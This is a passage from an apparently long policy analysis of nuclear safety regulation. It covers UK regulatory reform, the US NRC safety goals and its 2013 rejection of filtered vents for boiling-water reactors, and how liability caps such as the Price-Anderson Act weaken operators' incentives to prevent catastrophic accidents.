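### Is this deregulation?

Starmer wrote that the reform was "not deregulation" but "smarter regulation". Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex disagree. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the reform rests on assumption rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies any trade-offs. They also object that the government never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, and suspect that it wants to sustain the industry that builds nuclear submarines.

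They are at least partly right about trade-offs. If a lower disproportion factor lets the operator refuse the £100 million cooling system, severe accidents remain ten times as frequent as they would be with it. Refusing may be right, since the system costs several times its benefit, but the neighbours do lose some protection. The carbon argument for tolerating more nuclear risk also fails if wind and solar power could cut the same emissions for less. A military motive would be a reason to check the government's figures, though it would not make the reform wrong.

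A foreword to Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* backs the reform but warns that new rules will not deliver power stations without finance, skills and supply chains. Staffing may also explain some of the inspectors' caution. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* cites evidence from the trade union Prospect that funding cuts have left inspectors in "fire-fighting mode", with no capacity for advisory work. An inspector without time to discuss alternatives has good reason to insist on whatever another plant already does, and a new definition of gross disproportion would not give inspectors more time.

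39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) warns that Recommendation 8 could also change the test for every other high-hazard industry under the Health and Safety at Work Act. Applying a factor of 1 to every industry would keep the gap between nuclear and other limits but weaken the duty to spend on safety in all of them. Applying it only to nuclear sites could leave a chemical company with a stricter spending duty than a reactor operator, which would be hard to defend because the reactor's worst accident is so much larger.

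### Progress by late 2026

The expert panel missed its June deadline, and ONR was still waiting for its findings on 27 July. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* on 30 September that some key definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The article also describes an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, which found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

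Regulators have moved faster on changes that do not need the panel or a new law. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has revised its guidance on safety cases, the documents in which operators justify their plants, to encourage clearer and more proportionate arguments. On 30 September ONR published a policy explaining that good practice is a regulatory concept, not something the law prescribes. Inspectors can draw on practice from outside the nuclear industry, which should make it harder to insist on Sizewell B's lifting limit for a different kind of reactor.

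ONR closed its consultation on the draft principles on 18 September and plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026. If the panel reports its findings after that, ONR may soon have to revise its numbers again.

Legislation is further behind. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave very little detail, and 39 Essex Chambers could still only infer its contents at the end of July from Fingleton's report and the government's response. In early November, ministers introduced a separate bill, the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026). Its long title mentions radioactive waste but not nuclear safety or the duty to reduce risk.

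Lord Vallance, the minister overseeing the reforms, told a House of Commons committee that he was confident of finishing them by the end of 2027. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported in November that the government was still working to that date, although delays remained a concern. The government had planned to settle the definition of gross disproportion by the end of 2026, after a consultation on how to preserve the existing level of protection.

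## The US safety goals and the decision on filtered vents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety goals, which date from 1986, limit the risk to an average person living near a reactor, regardless of how many people live there. They do not cover contaminated land, and the NRC, unlike British regulators, does not limit how often a nuclear accident may kill 100 or more people. To impose a new safety measure on an existing reactor, the NRC must usually show that the measure is worth its cost. In 2012 its staff recommended filters on the vents of 31 reactors, at about $15 million per reactor, although the benefits they could price came to only a twelfth of the cost. The commissioners rejected the recommendation. The staff's best estimates support that decision, but they assumed accidents that would cost far less than Fukushima did.

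### The 0.1% rule

US law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear accidents but does not define it. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the legal standard is reasonable assurance of that protection, not the elimination of all risk. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The agency published draft goals in 1982, began testing a revised version in 1983 and adopted the final one in August 1986, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

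The final policy sets two qualitative goals. People living near a reactor should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. To make these goals measurable, the NRC added two numerical health objectives, each set at 0.1% of a risk that people already face.

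| Health objective | Whose risk counts | Ordinary yearly risk | Yearly limit (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident | Average person within 1 mile of the site | Fatal accident of any kind: about 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Fatal cancer from a reactor's operation, including accidents | People within 10 miles of the site | Fatal cancer from any cause: about 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |

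HSE calls a risk of 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. The first limit is half that risk, and the second is twice it. The commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people would have no special concern about living near a reactor. They added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

The NRC uses these objectives to judge its regulations as a whole, not to license particular plants. Testing one plant against them requires assumptions about weather, population and evacuation, so engineers usually rely on two simpler figures. The core damage frequency should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. The frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave and could kill some of them quickly, should be below 1 in 100,000 a year.

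In 1986 the commissioners also suggested limiting the chance of any large release, early or late, to 1 in a million a year. The staff tried for years to define "large" but gave up in 1993, because any definition would have made the limit hundreds or thousands of times stricter than the health objectives.

A reactor that only just meets the two simpler figures can still meet both objectives even if its accidents are severe. A reactor with one large early release every 100,000 years meets the first objective as long as each release kills no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. A reactor with core damage once every 10,000 years meets the second as long as each accident gives people within 10 miles no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer. Under the linear no-threshold model, a 2% chance corresponds to an average dose of 400 mSv, twenty times the yearly limit for British nuclear workers.

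Companies designing new reactors have aimed for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The commissioners praised that target in 1990 but refused to make it a requirement. British regulators did the reverse with their dose objectives in 2006.

### An exponent of 1.2

The first full set of proposed goals gave large accidents extra weight. It came in October 1980 from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews safety questions for the NRC. The committee wanted to count an accident with N early deaths as N^1.2 "equivalent" deaths. An accident that kills 100 people would then count as 251 deaths, about 2.5 times as many as 100 accidents with one death each. An accident that kills 1,000 people would count about four times as much as 1,000 accidents with one death each.

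The committee proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent each equivalent early death. Preventing one accident with 100 early deaths would therefore justify spending about $1.26 billion, compared with $500 million for preventing 100 separate deaths. It also proposed spending up to twice the value of any economic loss prevented, partly because some losses are impossible to quantify and partly to favour prevention over repair.

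The exponent would have affected spending more than it affected the limits on accidents. The committee's goal for early deaths works out at 0.4 equivalent deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, about a year's output from a large reactor. Its goal for melted fuel was a 1 in 10,000 chance a year. A reactor that just met the melting goal would break the early-death goal only if every melt caused more than about 1,000 early deaths. Without the exponent, the threshold would be 4,000. Few accident studies predict even 1,000, so the melting goal would nearly always have been the stricter limit, with or without the exponent.

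The NRC's 1982 draft left the exponent out. Participants in one of the agency's 1981 workshops had discussed risk aversion in a panel on ethics and economics and again in the closing session, according to the NRC's report. The agency's history of the goals, by Hossein Nourbakhsh, gives no reason for the omission. Part of the explanation is probably that the final objectives limit the risk to an individual, so they contain no death toll to raise to a power.

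The exponent would also have given no extra weight to the kind of catastrophe that reactors have mostly caused, because it applied only to early deaths and the committee counted later cancers one for one. Radiation caused no early deaths at Fukushima, so the exponent would not have increased the calculated harm from that accident.

Industry bodies made proposals at about the same time, and some were stricter about total harm than the goals the NRC adopted. The Atomic Industrial Forum suggested a limit of 0.1 expected deaths a year for every 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed a limit on property damage, under which an accident costing $300 million could happen once in 100,000 years and one costing ten times as much could happen a tenth as often. Even with the $300 million tripled for inflation, this would restrict a $150 billion accident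 to about once in 17 million years. The engineers started from what insurers would cover, and no operator could convincingly show that a large reactor meets the resulting limit.

### What the health objectives leave out

In 1985 the advisory committee pointed out that the cancer objective limits individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people the reactor affects. Suppose 10,000 people live within 10 miles of one reactor and a million live within 10 miles of another, and everyone faces exactly the maximum permitted risk. Both reactors comply, although the first causes 0.02 expected deaths a year and the second causes 2. The objective does not count people who live more than 10 miles away, whereas the 1982 draft had included everyone within 50 miles.

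Evacuation makes the health objectives easier to meet, because people who leave avoid the dose. A reactor could therefore meet both objectives even if an accident there would empty several towns for a generation. At the permitted core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, an accident as costly as Fukushima would have an expected loss of £13.5 million a year for each reactor, and the health objectives would measure almost none of it.

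In 1997 the NRC's staff noted that Chernobyl had shown land contamination to be a major harm that no safety goal covered. In 2000 they considered a numerical goal for land but advised against it, because predictions of contamination far from a plant were too uncertain. After Fukushima the NRC's advisory committee supported exploring a policy on economic harm, although three of its members preferred only to update the cost-benefit guidance. In March 2013 the commissioners decided to update only the guidance, and said that economic harm should not be treated as equivalent to a failure of adequate protection.

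Outside researchers have proposed goals that would fill the gap. Vicki Bier, a risk analyst at the University of Wisconsin, and her colleagues suggested a goal based on the number of people who would have to relocate. Richard Denning and Vinod Mubayi, nuclear safety researchers, measured the harm in money. They plotted how often hurricanes and other American disasters exceed a given loss, compared reactor accidents with that curve, and discussed an objective that the NRC could adopt.

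Suppose the 0.1% rule applied to financial losses from disasters, and that American disasters cost $100 billion a year. All reactors together could then cause up to $100 million of expected damage a year, or about $1 million each if there are 100 of them. A reactor whose worst accident would cost $150 billion could have that accident at most once in 150,000 years on average, which is 15 times stricter than the NRC's figure for core damage. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the limit would be once in 1,000 years.

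This sensitivity supports the staff's objection that the losses are too uncertain for a numerical goal. But leaving them out treats them as zero, and Chernobyl and Fukushima showed that they are not. The wide range of estimates is a better reason to set a rough limit with a margin than to set no limit.

Counting relocated people avoids having to price their losses, but the count depends on when the government lets them return. A regulator could improve a reactor's score by letting people live where radiation doses are higher. That might be the right policy, given the J-value finding that long-term relocation after Fukushima was not justified, but the reactor would look safer without having changed. A monetary measure would at least include the cost of the doses people received after returning home.

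Neither kind of goal would determine how much to spend on safety. Hurricanes are so costly that a reactor may add little to the total damage and still have a cheap improvement available. For existing plants, the NRC uses a separate test to decide how much to spend.

### The burden of proof on old reactors

A "backfit" is a change that the NRC requires at a plant it has already approved. The agency can demand one without weighing the cost if the plant breaks its licence or the rules, or if the change is necessary for adequate protection. Otherwise, under the backfit rule, the change must bring a "substantial increase" in protection that justifies the cost.

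For the first condition, the staff usually look at how much a measure would reduce the core damage frequency. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 a year or more clearly counts as substantial. This screening does not work for measures that contain radioactivity after the core has melted, because they leave the core damage frequency unchanged. Managers have to decide on those case by case.

The rule requires the NRC to prove that a safety measure beyond adequate protection is worth its cost. In Britain the burden of proof is on the operator, which has to show that a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit in order to refuse it. A filter could therefore be compulsory in Britain but optional in the United States, even for the same reactor.

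### The price of a dose

To compare a measure's health benefit with its cost, the NRC assigns a dollar value to collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, measured in person-rem. One rem is 10 mSv, so ten people who each receive 1 mSv have a collective dose of 1 person-rem. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, 1 person-rem corresponds to 0.0005 expected deaths.

The agency adopted $1,000 per person-rem for trial use in 1983. It later raised the figure to $2,000, was considering $4,000 by 2012, and adopted $5,200 in 2022. At the same 5% risk, these figures imply the following values for preventing a death.

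| Price of 1 person-rem | Implied value of preventing a death |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2 million |
| $2,000 | $4 million |
| $4,000 | $8 million |
| $5,200 | $10.4 million |

The figures are not fully comparable because they cover different things. In 1985 an NRC steering group concluded that $1,000 was enough to cover economic losses outside the plant as well as damage to health, but the agency now counts property separately. For the filters, avoided property damage outside the plant came to $600,000 per reactor. The avoided public doses would have been worth about $145,000 at the old price, so a single price of $1,000 would have left out most of the harm.

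The benefit arrives over the rest of the reactor's life, and the NRC discounts it with this formula:

present value = yearly benefit × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Here r is the discount rate and T is the number of years the reactor has left. At 3% and 25 years, the multiplier is 17.6. A measure that avoids 1 person-rem a year on average is then worth about $35,000, at $2,000 per person-rem. At a 7% discount rate, which the staff also tested, the multiplier is 11.8.

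### Thirty-one reactors like Fukushima's

The dispute about filters concerned 31 boiling-water reactors. Of these, 23 had a Mark I containment, the sealed structure that should hold radioactivity if the fuel melts, and 8 had a later version, Mark II. The reactors that melted at Fukushima had Mark I containments. Both designs use a pool of water to condense steam, and both are small, so pressure can rise quickly if cooling fails. In one earlier study of an American plant, a Mark I containment had about a 75% chance of failing once the core was damaged.

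Operators can prevent a rupture by venting gas to the outside. In March 2012 the NRC ordered all 31 reactors to have reliable vents, which would help operators cool the core before it melted. The NRC considered these vents necessary for adequate protection, so it did not consider their cost. The order did not require the vents to work after a meltdown, when the gas would be hot, radioactive and full of hydrogen.

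In November 2012 the NRC staff sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-12-0157, on what more to require. An enclosure, *Evaluation of Options*, compares a stronger vent that would survive a meltdown, costing about $2 million, with the same vent plus a filter, costing about $15 million. The filter would trap most of the radioactive particles before the gas escaped. The staff assumed a core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year and valued radiation doses at $2,000 per person-rem.

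| Present value per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public doses avoided | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Worker doses avoided | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property damage avoided outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property damage avoided at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| **Total benefit** | **$777,000** | **$1,339,000** |
| Installation | $2,000,000 | $15,000,000 |
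| Operation | None | $1,100,000 |
| NRC's own costs | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| **Cost minus benefit** | **$1.25 million** | **$14.8 million** |

For example, in the first line for the filter, the staff estimated that the vent and filter would cut the average public dose from 10.2 to 2.0 person-rem a year. Multiplying the difference of 8.2 by $2,000 and then by 17.6 gives about $290,000.

The stronger vent cost 2.6 times its priced benefit, and the filtered vent cost 12 times its own. A British disproportion factor of 3 would have made the stronger vent compulsory, but even a factor of 10 would not have been quite enough to require the filter.

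Avoided property damage accounts for 77% of the filter's benefit. A regulator who counted only health would have valued the filter at $309,000, about a fiftieth of its cost.

The cost was also uncertain. Some people the staff consulted thought a filter could cost $30 million to $45 million, and Power Magazine reported outside estimates of at least $30 million for the equipment. GAO, the congressional audit office, later found the staff's cost estimate was not reliable.

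### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The staff recommended filters because they judged that the benefits they had not valued in dollars were large enough to justify the cost. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* puts the cost for all 31 reactors at $520 million to $670 million and the benefits it values in dollars at $42 million to $87 million. Using the highest cost and the lowest benefit, the remaining benefits would have to be worth about $630 million, or $20 million per reactor, to make up the difference.

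Their best argument was that a single event could both melt the core and make the containment fail. The NRC had long accepted the weak containments because these reactors have many ways of getting water to the core, so a meltdown seemed unlikely. A low chance of melting multiplied by a high chance of containment failure gave about the same risk of a large release as in other designs. But a long loss of electricity, as happened at Fukushima, can disable many of the water supplies, and the loss of cooling then raises the pressure in the containment.

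The staff also noted that their calculation left out accidents at several reactors on one site, although three had melted down at Fukushima. Operators with a filter might vent earlier, because venting would release much less radioactivity. Most countries with these containments already required filters or planned to.

Several of the unpriced benefits rest on the same claim, that accidents are more frequent or more harmful than the model assumed. The loss of electricity, outside hazards, accidents at several reactors and general uncertainty are all reasons to think so. The staff acknowledged that each factor could be treated as a change in frequency or harm, which would have shown how wrong the model had to be for the vents to be worth their cost. Listing the factors separately made it easy to count the same doubt several times, and because the benefits had no price, they could be used to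 justify any cost.

### The commissioners' decision

The commissioners rejected the recommendation in March 2013. They chose the stronger vents instead, and the agency issued the order on 6 June, according to documents listed in *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (Kearney, 2017). Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff (Common Dreams, 2013). The campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2014) accused the agency of shielding a financially weak industry. Power Magazine noted that many observers saw the vote as a victory for the industry, but it also published a denial that the industry had opposed filters altogether. Nuclear companies had proposed that each plant work out its own way of trapping radioactivity, using its sprays and water pools, and filters if necessary.

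The commissioners left that possibility open by asking the staff to develop a rule on filtering. They ended the work in August 2015, after a new staff analysis found that the cancer risk to neighbours was already well below the health objective, so further measures could not substantially increase safety.

This conclusion follows from the safety goals, but it leaves out most of what the filters were for. In 2012, avoided property damage made up more than three quarters of the benefit that was given a monetary value. That benefit hardly mattered once the question became whether an average neighbour was safe enough. The risk to neighbours was also low partly because they would be moved out of their homes.

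### When would a filter pay for itself?

The staff's totals for the vent and filter together were a cost of $16.1 million and a benefit of $1.34 million. Because the benefits rise in proportion to the core damage frequency, breaking even would require core damage to be 12 times as frequent as 1 in 50,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,200 a year.

The table below repeats the calculation at the newer dose prices. The middle column shows whether the filter is worth adding to a reactor that already has the stronger vent. In that case the filter costs an extra $14.1 million and brings an extra $562,000 of benefit at the $2,000 price.

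| Price of 1 person-rem | Stronger vent alone | Filter added to a stronger vent | Vent and filter together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| $4,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,100 |
| $5,200 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 5,700 |

At today's value of $5,200 per person-rem of radiation dose avoided, the vent and filter together are worth $1.8 million, still $14.3 million less than they cost. The value per person-rem has risen 2.6-fold since the decision, but the total benefit rises by only 37%, because most of it is avoided property damage.

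Rose and Sweeting's historical rate of core melts, 1 in 3,700 a year, is high enough to justify the vent and filter together. But the commissioners could order the vent alone, and did, so the filter has to be justified separately, and the rate is too low for that. Recent American reactors also appear safer than the historical average. Wheatley and colleagues' analysis of near misses put their core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, the stronger vent is clearly worthwhile but the filter is not.

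Doubt about the size of the accident is therefore a better argument for filters than doubt about its frequency, which is weak on its own. In one of the staff's main simulations, a containment failure contaminated 72 square kilometres and caused $850 million of damage outside the plant. At Fukushima, compensation and clean-up cost about £85 billion, or £28 billion (roughly $36 billion) for each reactor that melted down. The cost per reactor was more than 40 times the damage in the simulation.

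The staff also ran a pessimistic case in which the containment's water pool and sprays trapped little radioactivity. The economic damage came to $33 billion, close to Fukushima's cost per reactor. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year, avoiding that damage is worth $11.6 million. In a similar simulation, a filter could avoid a public dose of nearly 4 million person-rem, which is worth another $2.8 million at the old dollar value per person-rem or $7.3 million at the new one.

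The total is $14.4 million at the old price, just above the $14.1 million cost of adding a filter, and $18.9 million at the new price. If American meltdowns would typically be as damaging as Fukushima, the filters were worth buying even at the staff's estimate of the frequency.

That "if" is a strong assumption, because it requires every meltdown to be as bad as the pessimistic case and the filter to prevent nearly all the damage. A filter cleans only the gas that passes through it, so it does not help if the containment leaks elsewhere. If one meltdown in four were that damaging and the others did no harm outside the plant, the benefit at the new price would fall to less than $5 million. A filter at $45 million would fail the test even in the pessimistic case. The commissioners' decision was therefore defensible, but because of considerations about property damage that their 2015 comparison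 with the health objective did not address.

### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 proposals

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to overhaul its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026. He told the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), to focus safety assessments on credible, realistic risks, and to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires.

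The rules that the NRC proposed in 2026 would remove ALARA, the principle that operators must reduce doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can. ALARA mainly affects routine work and routine releases. In that respect the proposal resembles ONR's plan to relax its levels for small doses, although ONR would keep the duty to reduce risk.

Removing ALARA would not by itself change the safety goals. The 1982 draft said that risks to society should be as low as reasonably achievable, but the NRC deleted those words in 1983. The backfit rule is a separate regulation with its own test, and the staff did not use ALARA to justify the filters. The requirements for severe accidents are not based on ALARA either. NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* explains that the agency has issued few of these requirements, mostly on matters such as hydrogen and emergency planning, and that after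 Fukushima it added requirements for equipment to handle core damage.

When the NRC published its history in August 2025, the safety goals had not changed since 1986. The commissioners have been less committed to putting them into regulations. In 2024 they removed the two health objectives from a draft licensing rule for new reactors and let applicants propose their own measures of overall risk.

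If the NRC abandoned the no-threshold model and treated small doses as harmless, it would count fewer cancers from an accident in its cost-benefit analysis. In the extreme case, where it gave doses no value at all, the benefit of the vent and filter would be 23% lower than at the $2,000 price, and the break-even frequency would rise from 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 3,200. The effect on property could be larger. The staff assumed that people would go home once their dose fell below 5 mSv a year. If the government allowed a higher dose, the staff would count fewer people as displaced and calculate a smaller loss, even if people were unwilling to return.

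For catastrophes, the instruction to focus on credible risks could matter more than the removal of ALARA. If the NRC let operators ignore any accident with a calculated frequency below 1 in a million a year, an operator that overlooked a shared cause of failure could ignore an accident hundreds of times as frequent as calculated. Before 2011, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi did not think a 13 m wave was credible enough to act on.

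## Liability caps: who pays for the worst nuclear accident

If an American reactor accident cost the public $200 billion, the nuclear industry would have to pay about $16 billion of it. The reactor's owner might pay only $166 million of that $16 billion. Japanese law sets no limit, but the owner of Fukushima Daiichi could not pay for its accident, and the state kept the company in business. In both countries, owners have too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, so regulators have to require safety measures that owners would not otherwise buy.

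### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities and reactor makers were unwilling to build without a limit on what they might owe. The Act makes reactor owners responsible for compensating the public. After a severe release they must also give up most of their legal defences. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the order in which the money would come:

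1. The site's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next part equally, up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. They pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident.
3. If that is not enough, a 5% surcharge raises each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Above that, the owners owe nothing more. Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

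The second layer would take more than six years to collect in full, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million of the $158 million per reactor in any one year.

No accident has led to claims large enough to reach the second layer. The largest claims followed Three Mile Island, where insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they had not spent.

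In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The date matters for new reactors, because existing ones keep their protection for as long as they run.

Some small reactors have much lower limits. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor for the retrospective premium, so its owner would owe $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts are not in the pool, and their total liability is capped at $560 million. This cap matters only if an accident could cause more damage than that. If the worst accident would cost $5.6 billion, for example, the cap would leave 90% of the loss to other people.

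### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan's 1961 compensation law makes the operator liable without limit, even if it was not at fault. But in 2011 the law required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for Fukushima Daiichi, about 1.3% of the ¥9.2 trillion that the government now expects compensation to cost. The law excuses operators after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", but the government decided that the tsunami did not qualify.

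TEPCO could not raise the rest by itself. In September 2011 the government set up a fund that cashes government bonds and passes the money to TEPCO for compensation. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities repay the fund over many years. In 2012 the state also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it a majority of the voting rights. Shareholders lost most of their investment, but the company never went bankrupt.

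In practice, Japan's arrangement came to resemble the American one, with a small first layer of coverage, a charge on every nuclear utility and state backing. The main difference is that TEPCO's owners could lose everything they had invested. The Congressional Research Service calculated a liability limit of $47.8 billion for a similar American accident at three reactors, because each reactor would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. By its count, damage to the public from Fukushima had already passed $90 billion.

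### What a ceiling does to the incentive to spend

If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs the public $200 billion, society's expected loss is $2 million a year. An operator liable for at most $16 billion has an expected loss of $160,000 a year.

A safety measure that removed the risk for $500,000 a year would leave society $1.5 million a year better off but the operator $340,000 a year worse off, so the operator would refuse it. The operator would recover the cost only if it were liable for at least $50 billion.

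The incentive is even weaker in practice because the whole industry shares the $16 billion. A company with one reactor would pay $165.9 million after an accident at its own reactor or at any of the other 94. If all 95 reactors have the same accident risk, the company's expected payment is about $158,000 a year, but its own safety spending can reduce that by only about $1,660.

| Who bears the loss | Largest loss | Expected loss per year | Is the $500,000 measure worth buying? |
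|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 billion | $2 million | Yes |
| Operator with unlimited liability and $40 billion of assets | $40 billion | $400,000 | No |
| Operator liable for $16 billion | $16 billion | $160,000 | No |
| US owner of 20 reactors | $3.3 billion | $33,000 | No |
| US owner of one reactor | $166 million | $1,660 | No |

A meltdown also destroys the reactor. If that costs a US owner another $10 billion, the owner's expected loss rises by $100,000 a year, which is still too little to justify the measure.

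Losing the plant gives owners a much stronger reason to prevent a meltdown than to contain one. Once the core has melted, most of the owner's loss has already happened. Reducing the public's loss from $200 billion to $20 billion would then save the owner nothing, because both figures are above the liability cap. The filters that the NRC rejected would mainly have reduced the public's loss, since two thirds of their benefit, measured in dollars, went to people outside the plant.

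The economist Steven Shavell analysed the general case in 1986 and called it the "judgment-proof problem". People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause treat the worst outcomes as if they cost only what they own. They take too little care, do too much of the dangerous activity and buy too little insurance. Someone in this position chooses the safety spending x that minimises

x + p(x) × min(D, A)

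where p(x) is the chance of an accident, D is the harm and A is the most that the person can lose. Suppose each additional $1 million a year halves the chance of the $200 billion accident. The best level of spending for society brings that chance down to about 1 in 140,000 a year. An operator with $16 billion at stake stops at about 1 in 11,000, which makes accidents 12.5 times as frequent.

A legal cap lowers A, but abolishing the cap would raise A only to the value of the company, and no reactor owner has $200 billion. Shavell argued in 1984 that this limit on what owners can pay is a reason for governments to regulate safety directly, because a regulator can require safety spending before an accident.

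How well regulation fills the gap is disputed. Anthony Heyes, an economist who has studied the Price-Anderson Act, described in the magazine Regulation (2002) how the City of Toronto and others challenged a similar Canadian cap in court in the 1990s. An expert witness, Ralph Winter, cited an Ontario Hydro memo as evidence that the utility still had discretion over safety spending under regulation and looked for cheaper alternatives. Winter concluded that the cap made accidents more likely, but could not estimate by how much.

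The problem hardly arises when the worst accident is small enough to insure. Suppose an airline has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a crash that kills 400 people, with damages of $5 million for each. A group of insurers can cover the $2 billion total. A device that halved the chance would save $1 million a year in expected claims. If the insurers can see that it works, they can lower the premium by about that much, which gives the airline nearly the same reason to buy the device as society has. This works even if the airline owns far less than $2 billion, as long as it must carry insurance.

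### What the cap is worth to the industry

If someone other than the operator bears the loss above the ceiling, the operator receives an implicit subsidy equal to the expected value of that loss. In the example, the subsidy is $184 billion × 1/100,000, or $1.84 million per reactor a year, which is about 0.02 cents per kilowatt-hour for a reactor generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the accident happened at the historical rate of core melts, 1 in 3,700 a year, the subsidy would be about $50 million a year, or 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

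Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer the risk from insurance prices. They fitted a log-logistic distribution, which has a heavy tail much like a Pareto distribution's, to the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They estimated the subsidy, which is the expected loss above the cap, at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million. It fell to $22 million after 1988, by which time Congress had raised the cap to about $7 billion.

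Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that the earlier study had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

Heyes later wrote in Regulation that both estimates were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that insurers know the true chance of a catastrophe and set their premiums accordingly, but they know no more about it than anyone else. The owner of a single-reactor site pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. If the premium covered only total losses, it would imply one about every 450 years. But it also has to cover small claims, lawyers and profit, so it is almost useless for estimating the chance of an accident expected once in 100,000 years.

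Estimates of large losses extrapolated from small ones also depend heavily on the shape of the tail. Suppose accidents costing more than $500 million happen once in 10,000 years at each reactor, and none can cost more than $1 trillion. With a Pareto tail exponent of 1.5, the expected loss above a $16 billion cap is about $15,000 per reactor per year. With an exponent of 0.7, which Sornette's team estimated from past accidents, it is about $1.2 million, or 75 times as much.

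Other researchers have asked different questions, and their answers widen the range further. The grid shows those answers converted to figures for a reactor generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

| Source | What it estimates | Amount per reactor a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Expected loss above the US cap after 1988 | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, corrected | $2.2 million to $5.5 million |
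| CE Delft | Expected uninsured loss in Europe | Several million euros |
| Schneider and Zweifel | What Swiss consumers would pay for more cover | $14 million |
| Versicherungsforen Leipzig | Price of full insurance in Germany | €1.4 billion to €23.6 billion |

CE Delft's *The external costs of nucleair power* compares possible damage with the €700 million of insurance that operators must carry under international agreements. It adds that risk aversion could make the cost dozens of times higher. In *How Much Internalization of Nuclear Risk Through Liability Insurance?*, Schneider and Zweifel (2004) found in a survey that a typical Swiss consumer would pay 0.14 US cents more per kilowatt-hour.

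The German figures, which The Ecologist reported as €0.139 to €2.36 per kilowatt-hour, are the outliers. The analysts assumed that insurers would have to save about €6 trillion within 100 years, however unlikely the accident was. The lower figure applies if Germany's 17 reactors share one fund, and the higher if each has its own. If a €6 trillion accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is €60 million a year. The study is stronger evidence that no insurer could hold enough money to cover such an accident than that nuclear electricity is underpriced by €0.139 to €2.36 per kilowatt-hour.

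### How much should risk aversion add?

People usually pay more for insurance than their expected loss, because losing most of what they own would hurt them more than many small losses adding up to the same sum. In *Risk aversion and the external cost of a nuclear accident*, Eeckhoudt, Schieber and Schneider (2000) applied this idea to a hypothetical accident in France that releases about 1% of the reactor core. They measured the accident's cost by what people would pay beforehand to avoid the risk, and found that risk aversion multiplied the expected cost by about 20.

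They used a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the assumption behind the version of Weitzman's theorem described earlier. For a small chance of losing a share s of one's wealth, the most that it is worth paying to remove the risk is then approximately

expected loss × 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of wealth lost | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |

A multiplier of 20 therefore fits people who would lose about 95% of everything they have.

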